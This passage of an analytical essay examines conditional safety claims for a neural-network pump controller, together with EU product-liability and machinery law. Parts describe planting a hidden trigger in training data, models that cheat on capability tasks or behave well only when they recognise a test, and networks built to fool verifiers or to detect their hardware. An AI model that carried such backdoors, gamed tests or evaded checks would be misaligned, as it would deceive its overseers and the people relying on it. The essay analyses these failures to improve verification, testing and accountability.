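Now suppose that someone who wanted to flood the tank caused the failure deliberately, by secretly adding examples to the training data. From those examples, the network learned to switch the pump off after the readings 8.41, 9.12 and 8.41 m, in that order. The failure is now produced by the network's own weights, even though an outsider caused it.

The enchanted glass is a case of this kind, because the sorcerer is an outsider who creates an intrinsic property. Handfield adds a soldier without armour whom a sorcerer enchants so that he will grow scales if anyone attacks him. Handfield says the soldier is no longer vulnerable once the spell is in place. If the origin of the intrinsic property doesn't matter for the soldier, it doesn't matter for the network either, and the network lacked the disposition to pump from the moment it learned the trigger.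 An attacker who leaves the network alone and sends it a false reading of 7 m is more like the sorcerer who waits beside the glass, and that attack would fool a sound controller too.

Setting off the trigger takes both the outsider's sequence and the network's response to it. Lewis discusses cases like this, where two things are disposed to produce a result together, and notes that people can describe the disposition as belonging to either or to both. So if an investigator asks only whether the outsider or the network caused the flood, both answers may be correct.

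An exception such as "unless someone tampers with the controller" is therefore ambiguous about when the tampering happens. The owner will probably take it to mean tampering after delivery, while the supplier can say it also covers tampering during training. The wording "if nobody alters the network after delivery" removes the ambiguity, and the planted trigger then makes the claim false. A supplier who doesn't want to promise so much can add the assumption that nobody tampered with the training data, and provide records of who had access to it.

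Testing is poor evidence for that assumption. There are about 8.1 million sequences of three readings between 8.00 m and 10.00 m, so a million tests with random sequences would have an 88% chance of missing the trigger. Better tests can't always solve the problem either. Theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can in some cases plant a trigger that no efficient test will reveal.

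### How much an exclusion rule can change a result

The treatment of a system's own conduct can also change a published number. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated:

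| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The largest value is more than twenty times the smallest, although both come from the same runs of the same model. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The two larger values are therefore poor estimates of the model's ability, but they are still good evidence that the rule matters.

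Suppose a model attempts one long task ten times, succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers discard the runs with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail, discarding those runs inflates its success rate.

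A time horizon measures capability rather than safety, but safety tests need similar rules. Suppose testers simulate the tank 1,000 times and it overflows in ten runs, nine of them after the controller drained the tank and opened the refill gate. If all ten count as failures, the failure rate is 1%. If the testers discard the nine because the inflow exceeded its assumed limit, the rate is one in 991, or about 0.1%. The exclusion makes the controller look about ten times safer by removing the failures it caused.

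### What would settle the question in practice

AI developers also have to decide what a model's behaviour in tests is evidence of. OpenAI's September 2026 text on safety cases for training concerns models that are still changing. A safety case for such a model has to rely either on good test behaviour surviving further training or on safeguards that work however the model behaves. Anthropic's risk assessments concern particular models and rely partly on how those models behave in tests. That evidence depends on the assumption that a model would behave the same way if it didn't recognise the test.

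In Kittle's terms, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test has one disposition for tests and another for ordinary use. Its good behaviour in tests is real, but it isn't evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use. Developers can check for this by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use and comparing the results with records of ordinary use.

After a failure, investigators can often find out whether the cause was inside the controller. Choi suggests that when people are unsure whether a thing has a disposition, they consider whether an exact duplicate of it, under the same laws of nature, clearly has it. Nobody can make an exact duplicate of a glass, but anyone with access to a network's weights can copy them. The owner of the tank could make two exchanges:

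- Run a copy of the network on a clean computer with the same sequence of readings. If it again switches the pump off at 9.37 m, the fault is in the network.
- Connect a simple, well-understood controller to the original gauge and pump. If the pump again fails to run at a high reading, something at the site is at fault.

A planted trigger would show up in the first exchange if the investigators replay the readings that set it off. The exchange could miss a network like the one Szász and colleagues built, which detects features of its hardware and behaves differently on another machine. Investigators should therefore repeat the exchange on the same model of computer as the original.

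Before delivery, the supplier and owner can agree on which parts belong to the controller, from what date tampering counts, and which test runs anyone may exclude. If they can't agree on which runs to exclude, the supplier can report the failure rate both with and without the disputed runs, as METR did with its time horizons.

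## How often stated assumptions fail in practice

No study seems to have followed a large group of deployed controllers and counted how often the assumptions behind their conditional safety claims turned out to be false. Instead, researchers have surveyed what engineers assume, searched verified programs for bugs, and attacked previously verified or tested networks.

### What engineers write down

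Li and colleagues, whose formula links a guarantee about a model to one about the real world, also used a three-step process to count the assumptions in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. Forty-three of the papers were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about checking systems while they run.

1. They read each paper for its guarantees, the conditions attached to them, and anything the authors wrote about what would happen if a condition failed. They looked for phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume".
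2. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, such as "sensing" or "model validity", and revised the labels until new papers fitted them.
3. They sorted the labels into four categories and coded a sample of 10–20% twice to check for consistency.

This produced 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, which received 637 labels between them:

| Category | Share of labels | Example from the tank |
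|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | A single number describes the water level |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Rain and runoff add at most 0.1 m per step |
| Physical | 18.7% | The pump removes 1 m per step on command |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The gauge errs by at most 1 m |

The assumption that failed at Taum Sauk belongs to the smallest category. Explicit assumptions about neural components, faults and tampering, and human behaviour were also rare, and each of their labels made up less than 6% of the total. Papers that used neural networks usually treated them as another part of the model. Li and colleagues expected perception to matter most for safety, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees.

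One of the surveyed papers states its sensing assumption explicitly. Its safety guarantee allows at most k missing measurements in any m consecutive ones. A tank's contract could likewise allow one missing reading in any ten, and a simple counter in the control box could check this.

Many of the safety guarantees also hold only from certain starting states, which is easy to forget after a restart. The tank's contract assumes that the water starts at or below 8 m, so it guarantees nothing if an operator restarts the controller at 9.5 m. The proof would still work from that level, but the operator can't learn this from the contract.

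The survey left out security research, which presumably covers tampering more often, so the low count for tampering may partly reflect the choice of papers. Li and colleagues add that they may have counted some assumptions about sensors and networks under their broadest label, which covers properties of the mathematical model. Authors may also have cut assumptions to meet a page limit.

Even a perfect count would show only which assumptions people state. The survey recorded what authors said would happen if an assumption failed, but not whether any assumption had failed. An assumption that appears in few papers may nearly always hold, or it may be one that nobody thought to check.

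### Bugs around verified programs

Better evidence about failures comes from ordinary software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that hold copies of the same data and must keep them consistent. The researchers read the code, disturbed the network and the file system on purpose, and checked whether bugs from one program also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

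| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the outside world. For example, Verdi's server was written as if one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. When only part of a request had arrived, the server tried to read it anyway and crashed.

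Chapar's proof assumed that the network never loses or repeats a message, but the program sent its messages by a method that allows both. Suppose one client writes a question and another reads it and writes a reply. If the network then repeats an older message, the older text can overwrite the question. A third client will then see the reply without the question, which the proof was supposed to rule out.

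Chapar's developers responded, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties stated in the formal model, and they suggested repairs. But the guarantee didn't apply to anyone running Chapar on an unreliable network, just as a guarantee about a tank doesn't apply when its gauge pipe is bent.

The bugs in the verification tools are more alarming, because they affect the evidence for every other claim. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The program that read the prover's output stopped after the first message, which reported no errors, and missed the next one, which reported the crash. As a result, every program passed verification, including one with a false assertion. In another case, the verifier reported that the files had passed when a user interrupted it partway through.

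Engineers can catch the first fault with little effort by giving the verifier a program they know is wrong and seeing whether the verifier rejects it. The owner of the tank could ask for the same test with a network that never pumps. Fonseca and colleagues included such checks in a set of testing tools that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

The two bugs in specifications were harder to classify. IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice, which could be serious if the request was a payment. Its developers didn't consider this a bug, because they understood the promised property differently.

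The zero in the last row of the table is evidence in favor of verification. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to write correctly. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four comparable systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of those 12.

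Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A verified part can break a proven property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching mistake that hides it. This protection is weaker if the same person writes both the program and the specification, because one misunderstanding can cause both mistakes. The researchers recommend that someone else write the tests for the specification.

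An earlier study they cite tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. It also concluded that verification reduces bugs but does not replace testing.

Fonseca and colleagues warn readers not to compare the number of bugs in the verified and unverified systems. The verified systems were research prototypes. The unverified ones were larger and had many more users and features, and their bugs came from users' reports instead of a deliberate search. The researchers also concentrated on source code, so they could have missed faults elsewhere.

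The study is most useful as a guide to where to look for faults. The faulty connecting code, tools and specifications typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on. In the tank, the corresponding places are the wire from the gauge, the program that converts the gauge's voltage to metres, and the signal to the pump. If the program reads a missing signal as 0 m, the tank may overflow even though the network behaves as verified.

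### A proof that left out time

The proof for seL4 failed in a different way. seL4 is a small operating-system core that keeps programs on the same computer apart, so that one can't read another's secrets. In 2013 its developers proved that it enforces this separation. Böhme, who uses the case in his theory of why security claims stay unreliable, reports that the core had 8,700 lines of code and the proof had 200,000.

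Four years later, the Spectre attack bypassed the guarantee. To save time, many processors predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can still affect how long later operations take. An attacker who measures these small timing differences can work out a secret that influenced the discarded work.

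For the tank, an equivalent would be a burglar who can't read the gauge but can hear the pump. The pump runs at full rate whenever the reading is 8 m or more, so the burglar can learn something about the water level from the noise. A proof that nobody can read the gauge's signal would be correct, but wouldn't prevent this.

The proof didn't require that the time an operation takes be independent of secrets, so Spectre could work without an error in the 8,700 lines. Böhme notes that this property is hard to add because engineers have to define it in terms of what processors do. They could forbid the kind of guessing that Spectre exploits, but preventing a related attack called Meltdown would require another rule, about the processor's short-term memory, and future designs may need more.

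Many processors already made such guesses when the seL4 proof appeared. On those machines, the assumption that timing reveals no secrets was false from the start, even before researchers discovered the attack.

A system can also lack isolation because someone set it up incorrectly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A claim that such tests are harmless if the models are isolated would still have been true, but only vacuously, because the models were not isolated.

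### Verified networks and rounded numbers

Many tools for verifying neural networks assume that the computer does exact arithmetic, but real computers round their numbers. Researchers have studied this assumption especially closely to find out whether the rounding errors are ever large enough to matter.

Most of these experiments concern image classifiers. A proof that a classifier is robust at an image gives an interference budget, such as a certified radius. If the proof is wrong, the real budget is smaller than the owner thinks.

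In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) describe a three-step attack on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They used a verifier that is supposed to settle every case with either a proof or a counterexample.

1. They darkened an image until the verifier only just reported that the network was robust there. A further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would have reversed the result.
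2. They used the verifier to find the nearby image that came closest to changing the network's answer.
3. They made tiny random changes to that image until the real software gave a different answer.

Tests on 32 images of each type, with five ways of running each network, found a counterexample in 82 of 320 cases (26%). The first step is a search for images where even the smallest error matters, so 26% is not the share of proofs that are wrong for ordinary images.

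The differences between the five ways of running the networks, which all used the same weights, may matter more to a buyer. The attack worked in 32 of 64 cases with a fast method that makes larger rounding errors, and in 8 or 9 of 64 with the other two methods that ran on graphics processors. A supplier who switches to a faster routine after delivery can therefore make a proof false without changing the network.

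Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, considered a dishonest designer. They built a small network containing the sum

10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1.

A designer can build a network that contains a sum like 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 1 or 0 in floating-point arithmetic depending on the order of operations. The designer controls that order in the deployed network but knows that the verifier's software will probably rearrange the sum. If it does, the network behaves differently during verification than in use.

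Three solvers, the programs a verifier uses to search for counterexamples, were tested on 8,500 versions of the network. A counterexample existed every time, but every solver reported that there was none. With the same device attached, a network that reads digits passed verification exactly as it had before, but a top-left pixel brighter than 5% of the maximum could trigger any behaviour the designer wanted.

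An inspector would notice a weight of 10¹⁷, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking numbers. This still fooled the verifier in nearly all cases. Changing the weights very slightly defeats this attack, but they suspect that others are possible. Szász and colleagues supported that suspicion in 2025 by building networks that detect the hardware they run on.

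Both older attacks targeted a verifier that itself rounds its numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a certifier that does its own calculations exactly and has a machine-checked proof, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

The certifier works as follows. Suppose that a network gives "pump" a score 0.9 higher than "don't pump", and that this lead changes by at most 2 for each metre that the reading changes. A change of 0.3 m can reduce the lead by at most 0.6, so the network will still choose "pump". In general, the certifier accepts an input if

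lead > L × ε,

where L is the greatest rate at which the lead can change and ε is the permitted change in the input. In the example, 0.3 is left over. The true L may also be smaller than the certifier's figure, which adds a further margin. Rounding can make the certificate false only if its errors exceed both margins together.

Murray ran three searches for false certificates on networks that classify digits, clothes and photographs.

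- He first looked for any false certificate at all, and found 30 for each network before stopping. They concerned changes of between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice.
- He then looked at ordinary test images and the much larger changes for which people had evaluated the networks, between 0.141 and 0.3. He found no false certificates.
- Finally, he altered the networks as a dishonest supplier might. This time he found false certificates for 0.25% of the certified digits, 2.5% of the clothes and 7.9% of the photographs.

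Murray altered the digit network by adding a million to every value in the last hidden layer and then subtracting the effect from the output. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and it leaves L unchanged. But the network stores its values in single precision, in which numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart. Adding a million to 0.3 and then subtracting it therefore gives 0.3125. Thousands of such errors can add up to the whole margin.

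The altered network classified 98.33% of the test digits correctly, compared with 98.40% before the change. A buyer who measured its accuracy would not have noticed the alteration, and the certifier gave nearly the same results for both versions. The true percentages of false certificates may be higher than those reported, because the search could have missed some.

Murray's solution is to require a larger lead that allows for the most that rounding could change the scores anywhere within the permitted distance. The new check rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false. It also rejected some that were probably sound, but this loss was small except for the photographs, and measuring the network before delivery recovered most of it. The mathematics behind the check has a machine-checked proof, but the program that performs the check does not.

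These results suggest that an owner who trusts the supplier can worry much less about rounding than about the gauge. One who doesn't should ask for a certificate that accounts for rounding, and for a description of the hardware and software it applies to. The experiments didn't test the networks in a control loop, so they can't show whether a false certificate would lead to an accident. A wrong action at one step may cause no harm if the controller corrects it at the next.

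### An opponent who chooses the situation

Some claims about learned policies rest on long experience rather than proof. By 2022 the program KataGo played Go better than any human, so people might reasonably have expected it to beat a weak opponent almost every time.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into positions where it made serious blunders, rather than by playing Go well.

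Without further training, the attack also worked against superhuman Go programs other than KataGo. Human experts could learn the attack and win consistently without a computer's help. Training KataGo against it didn't remove the underlying weakness.

The unstated assumption was that opponents would play much like those KataGo had faced before. This held for a great many games, but an opponent with a reason to break the assumption could then do so nearly every time. The saboteur who waits for a wet week also exploits the difference between ordinary conditions and those an adversary chooses.

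The comparison between KataGo and a physical controller is limited. A Go player makes half the moves, whereas a saboteur at the tank may control one gauge or nothing. The attackers could also practise against KataGo, and a water company can make such practice much harder by keeping copies of its controller away from strangers. Nobody had proved a theorem about KataGo's play, so the result is evidence against relying on a good record, not against verification. It also dates from 2022, so it can't show how well later Go programs resist such attacks.

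### Why there is no overall failure rate

These numbers can't be combined into a general figure, such as the share of conditional claims that fail each year. That would require a representative group of deployed systems, a list of the assumptions made about each one, and a check of every assumption over a known period. None of these studies has all three.

The failure rate in the bug study depends on what we count. It is 100% if we count systems with bugs, since all three had them, and zero if we count only bugs in the verified protocols. Overall, there were 16 bugs in about 108,000 lines of code and proof, or one in every 6,750 lines. None of these figures gives the chance that a user will lose data this year, because that depends on how often the network repeats a message at the wrong moment, which the study didn't measure.

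In Murray's experiments, the rate of false certificates for photographs was zero in a search with untampered weights and at least 7.9% in a search with tampered weights, using the same certifier and test images. Averaging the two rates would require assuming how many suppliers are dishonest, and the experiments provide no evidence about that.

Owners can still estimate how often a particular assumption fails when the failures are mainly due to chance. Suppose a company inspects the gauges of 1,000 similar tanks and finds two that are wrong by more than a metre. The estimated rate is 0.2%, and with 95% confidence the true rate lies between about 0.02% and 0.7%. The company can use this estimate to decide how often to inspect.

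It does not protect against an intruder who steals the one password shared by all 1,000 gauges, because an inspection the day before the attack would still have found only two faults.

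## Who answers for harm that falls under an exception

Suppose an intruder with that password makes one tank's gauge read 3 m low. The controller leaves the pump off, and the water floods a house below. The supplier had claimed that the level stays below 10 m "unless the sensors are tampered with", and the claim is still true. But the resident needs money for repairs, and the police may never find the intruder.

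Whether the exception clause protects the supplier depends on the law and, in some industries, on technical standards. Lawmakers and standards bodies have four ways of separating a controller's failure from someone else's act. They can require makers to plan for foreseeable misuse, require controllers to withstand foreseeable attacks, handle deliberate acts in a separate security process, or require makers to compensate victims even if a third party contributed to the harm. A supplier in the European Union can face several of these approaches at once.

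### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

If makers were responsible only for the uses they recommend, they could avoid responsibility for most accidents by listing few uses in the manual. The EU's AI Act prevents this with two definitions in *Article 3*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A system's "intended purpose" depends on its sales materials as well as its instructions and technical documentation, so a brochure that promises protection from floods counts. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that could result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including AI systems.

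The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has a narrower version. Intended use depends on the instructions alone. Misuse counts only if it may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", and makers must include such misuse in their risk assessment. Protective devices must also "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational". A maker subject to this rule would have to consider how easily a technician tired of false alarms could raise the shutdown probes, as employees did at Taum Sauk.

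A saboteur doesn't fit these definitions well, because someone who falsifies a gauge reading isn't really using the controller, even if the sabotage is foreseeable. Both laws have separate provisions about attackers, which suggests that their drafters didn't expect "misuse" to cover them.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. It explicitly excludes deliberate abuse and cyberattacks. But an act can be both deliberate and foreseeable. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the attention monitor is deliberately abusing the system, but designers could have predicted it.

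Lawmakers can also assign responsibility according to how much effort the outsider needs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, does this in a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies even to a system made for other purposes if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A similar rule for the tank would excuse the supplier if the intruder had to rebuild the gauge, but not if the intruder needed only a factory-set password. This is close to an interference budget, although nobody has quantified "significant".

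### Duties to withstand attack

The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". This removes most of the force of the tank's exception clause, because the controller must cope with sensor tampering.

The AI Act similarly requires systems it classes as high-risk to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" that exploit the system's vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Both laws cover an attack through a factory-set password. Bending the gauge pipe with a crowbar arguably exploits no vulnerability in the AI system, but the machinery law's wording could still cover it.

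Both duties depend on what is appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Under the Machinery Regulation, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the maker must come as close to it as possible. Neither law specifies how many corrupted gauges a tank must tolerate. Because "appropriate" leaves so much open, *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes "conceptual tests" for applying it.

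The machinery rules are much stricter about a controller's own faults. They require that neither faults in the hardware or logic nor errors in the logic lead to a hazardous situation. If the network switches the pump off at exactly 9.37 m, the supplier can't treat that quirk as outside interference, regardless of how the philosophical debate about dispositions is resolved.

### A separate process for deliberate acts

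Aviation and the car industry deal with attacks in a separate process, partly because the failure rates that safety engineers use don't predict what an attacker will do. Aviation regulators call these attacks "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". Under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers road vehicles, engineers identify what an attacker could harm, trace the possible routes of attack, judge how feasible each one is and decide what to do about the risk.

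When separate teams handle safety and security, a safety document can say "This analysis does not cover tampering" if another document does cover it and somebody is responsible for that document. Otherwise, both documents may leave out a threat. For example, suppose a tank's safety team excludes all deliberate acts and its security team considers only electronic ones. The security team would consider an intruder who logs in to a gauge, but neither team would consider one who attacks a pipe with a crowbar. The tank's supplier could prevent this by noting, next to each exclusion in the safety case, which part of the security analysis covers it.

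EU law still mostly treats these industries separately. The Machinery Regulation excludes most motor vehicles and many aeronautical products. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, also leaves cars and civil aviation to their own laws, according to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The AI Act has some influence on aviation, because regulators must take its high-risk requirements into account when they adopt certain aviation rules about AI safety components. The Omnibus extends this duty to more of those rules.

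### Liability that a third party's act does not reduce

The duties above govern how makers build a product. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), determines who compensates the victims. It covers software and controllers, even controllers built into a fixed structure such as a reservoir.

When a defect and an outsider's act together cause damage, the maker's liability to the victim is "not reduced or disallowed" because of the outsider. gdpr.blog.hu's *Product liability cybersecurity vulnerability as defectiveness of a product* (2024) points to recital 55 of the Directive, which applies this principle when a third party exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The same rule covers an outsider's omissions, so the supplier can't pay the resident less because the water company left the gauge cabinet unlocked. Liability can be reduced only if the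 victim, or someone the victim is responsible for, was also at fault. The Directive also forbids contract terms that limit or exclude liability to the injured person.

To be compensated, the victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning that it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The duties to withstand attack therefore affect compensation too. If the resident shows that the controller breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court must presume that it was defective, although the supplier can try to rebut this.

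The exception clause could still have some influence, because courts consider how the maker presented the product, including its labelling and instructions. But the resident probably never saw the clause. Courts must also consider any failure by a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". A controller meant to prevent floods is probably such a product.

The supplier has other defences:

- The defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the cause was software, or a lack of necessary security updates, within the maker's control.
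- Nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the maker controlled the product.

An owner who retrains the network can also become liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.

If another company made the defective gauge, the resident can claim from that company, from the supplier or from both. If the supplier pays, it may try to recover the money from the gauge maker. A small software company can agree with the supplier in advance that the supplier won't seek to recover money from it for a defect in its code, but the resident can still sue the software company directly.

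Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive, and it doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes. If the flood also ruins the water company's workshop, the company has to rely on its contract or on other national law, and the exception clause may then determine who pays.

### Dates and the 2026 changes

Most of these rules did not yet apply in early October 2026:

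| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| AI Act definitions | since 2 February 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive | to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation, including the duty about malicious third parties | from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act Article 15, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists | from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 15, for AI in certain regulated products | from 2 August 2028 |
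| Matching requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | by 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the liability date as "after 9 December 2026", but a correction in May 2026 moved it forward by one day. The Directive takes effect through national laws, which may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive unless it allows this.

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also removed machinery from the products to which those duties apply directly, and the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. That regulation already included a duty to withstand malicious third parties, which still applies from January 2027.

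A pump controller can still come under the AI Act directly, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the water supply. But a large exception lets makers keep selling new units of a model without meeting the Act's high-risk duties if the model was lawfully on the market before those duties begin and its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining a network counts as a significant change, so retraining a learned controller could take it outside the exception.

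### The altered sensor under all four rules

Suppose that the supplier launches a new controller in January 2029 and sells it, with its gauge, to a water company. Two months later, the intruder logs in with the factory-set password and causes the flood. The supplier relies on its exception for sensor tampering:

| Rule | Does the exception help the supplier? | Evidence for the supplier | Evidence against the supplier |
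|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse | Probably, since the intruder was not a user | A record of the outside login | Signs that a technician made the change, in a way that was easy to predict |
| Duty to withstand attack | No, if the attack was foreseeable and the protection inadequate | A risk assessment and the results of attack tests | Earlier warnings about factory-set passwords |
| Separate security process | Only in the safety document | A security analysis that covers the gauge | An analysis that omits the gauge |
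| Product liability to the resident | No, if the product was defective | Proof that the product was sound, or that nobody could have discovered the defect | The damage, the defect and the link between them |

The separate process is only an analogy here, since neither the aviation rules nor ISO/SAE 21434 covers a water tank.

Product liability matters most to the resident, who is unlikely to understand the network or have access to its records. Under the Product Liability Directive, once the resident has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. If the supplier does not, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the resident shows that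 it is likely. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

The Machinery Regulation requires machinery to record legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software, which should produce some of the evidence needed. These records could provide the independent explanation that Pietroski and Rey would demand from anyone who blames an overflow on tampering. A login record might help the supplier in a dispute with the water company, but it would do little against the resident's claim, since an outsider's involvement doesn't reduce liability for a defect.

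Some records may be deleted before the resident asks for them. The resident has three years to begin a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but makers of machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour must keep data on safety-related decisions for only one year. It isn't clear that a network with fixed weights counts as self-evolving. The regulation requires this data exclusively to show authorities that the machine complies, so a court might have to decide whether the resident can see it. A resident's lawyer should ask for the data early.

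The result could be different with a more capable attacker. Suppose the gauge has a unique password and signs its readings, but the intruder bribes two employees, steals the signing key and replaces the gauge inside a locked room. A court might find that the product was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. The supplier would then owe the resident nothing under the Directive, with or without an exception clause. The resident would have to seek compensation from the intruder, or perhaps from the water company under national law.

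### Narrow or broad exceptions

People who favour narrow exceptions argue that makers will improve security only if they have to pay for the harm that poor security allows. Suppose that each year one tank in 2,000 suffers a sensor attack that causes €1 million of damage, an average of €500 per tank. Signed readings would cost €100 per tank each year and prevent 80% of the damage, or €400 per tank. A supplier who has to pay for flood damage will add signed readings, while one whose exception covers tampering saves €100 per tank by leaving them out. The water company may not ask for them either, since the houses below would suffer most of the damage. Making the intruder liable is fair, but it helps little if the intruder is abroad or has no money.

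Supporters of broad exceptions reply that nobody knows the figure of one in 2,000. Suppliers who can't estimate their liability may overcharge for controllers or stop selling them. "Reasonably foreseeable" also tends to expand with hindsight, because almost any attack looks predictable once it has happened. EU lawmakers have accepted part of this argument. According to heise's *Software providers beware*, they exempted non-commercial open-source software from the Directive to avoid hindering innovation and research.

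Someone else may also be able to prevent the harm more cheaply. Suppose the water company could prevent the same 80% of the damage by spending €20 a year on managing its passwords. That would leave €100 of expected damage per tank. Signed readings that prevented 80% of the remainder would save €80 but cost €100, so they would no longer be worthwhile. On this view, the law should put pressure on the water company instead of the supplier. But a supplier who pays for floods has a reason to design a gauge that won't start until someone changes the password, which may work better than relying on every customer to remember.

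Broad exceptions keep claims provable, but that doesn't justify releasing the supplier from liability. A mathematician can prove that the tank stays below 10 m if the gauge errs by at most 1 m, but can't use "no reasonably foreseeable attack succeeds" as a premise until someone makes it precise. The supplier can publish a narrow theorem and still compensate people for floods that the theorem doesn't cover. The Directive allows this, since a product can be defective even when the claim about it is true.

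Suppliers have a reason to avoid narrow exceptions. A supplier that writes "unless the sensors are tampered with" creates evidence that it foresaw tampering, so its lawyers may prefer "unless something interferes", which gives buyers less information. The Machinery Regulation reduces the benefit of being vague, because makers have to assess foreseeable risks anyway and a court can order them to disclose the assessment. The assessment would either show that the supplier foresaw tampering or leave the supplier to explain why it was omitted.
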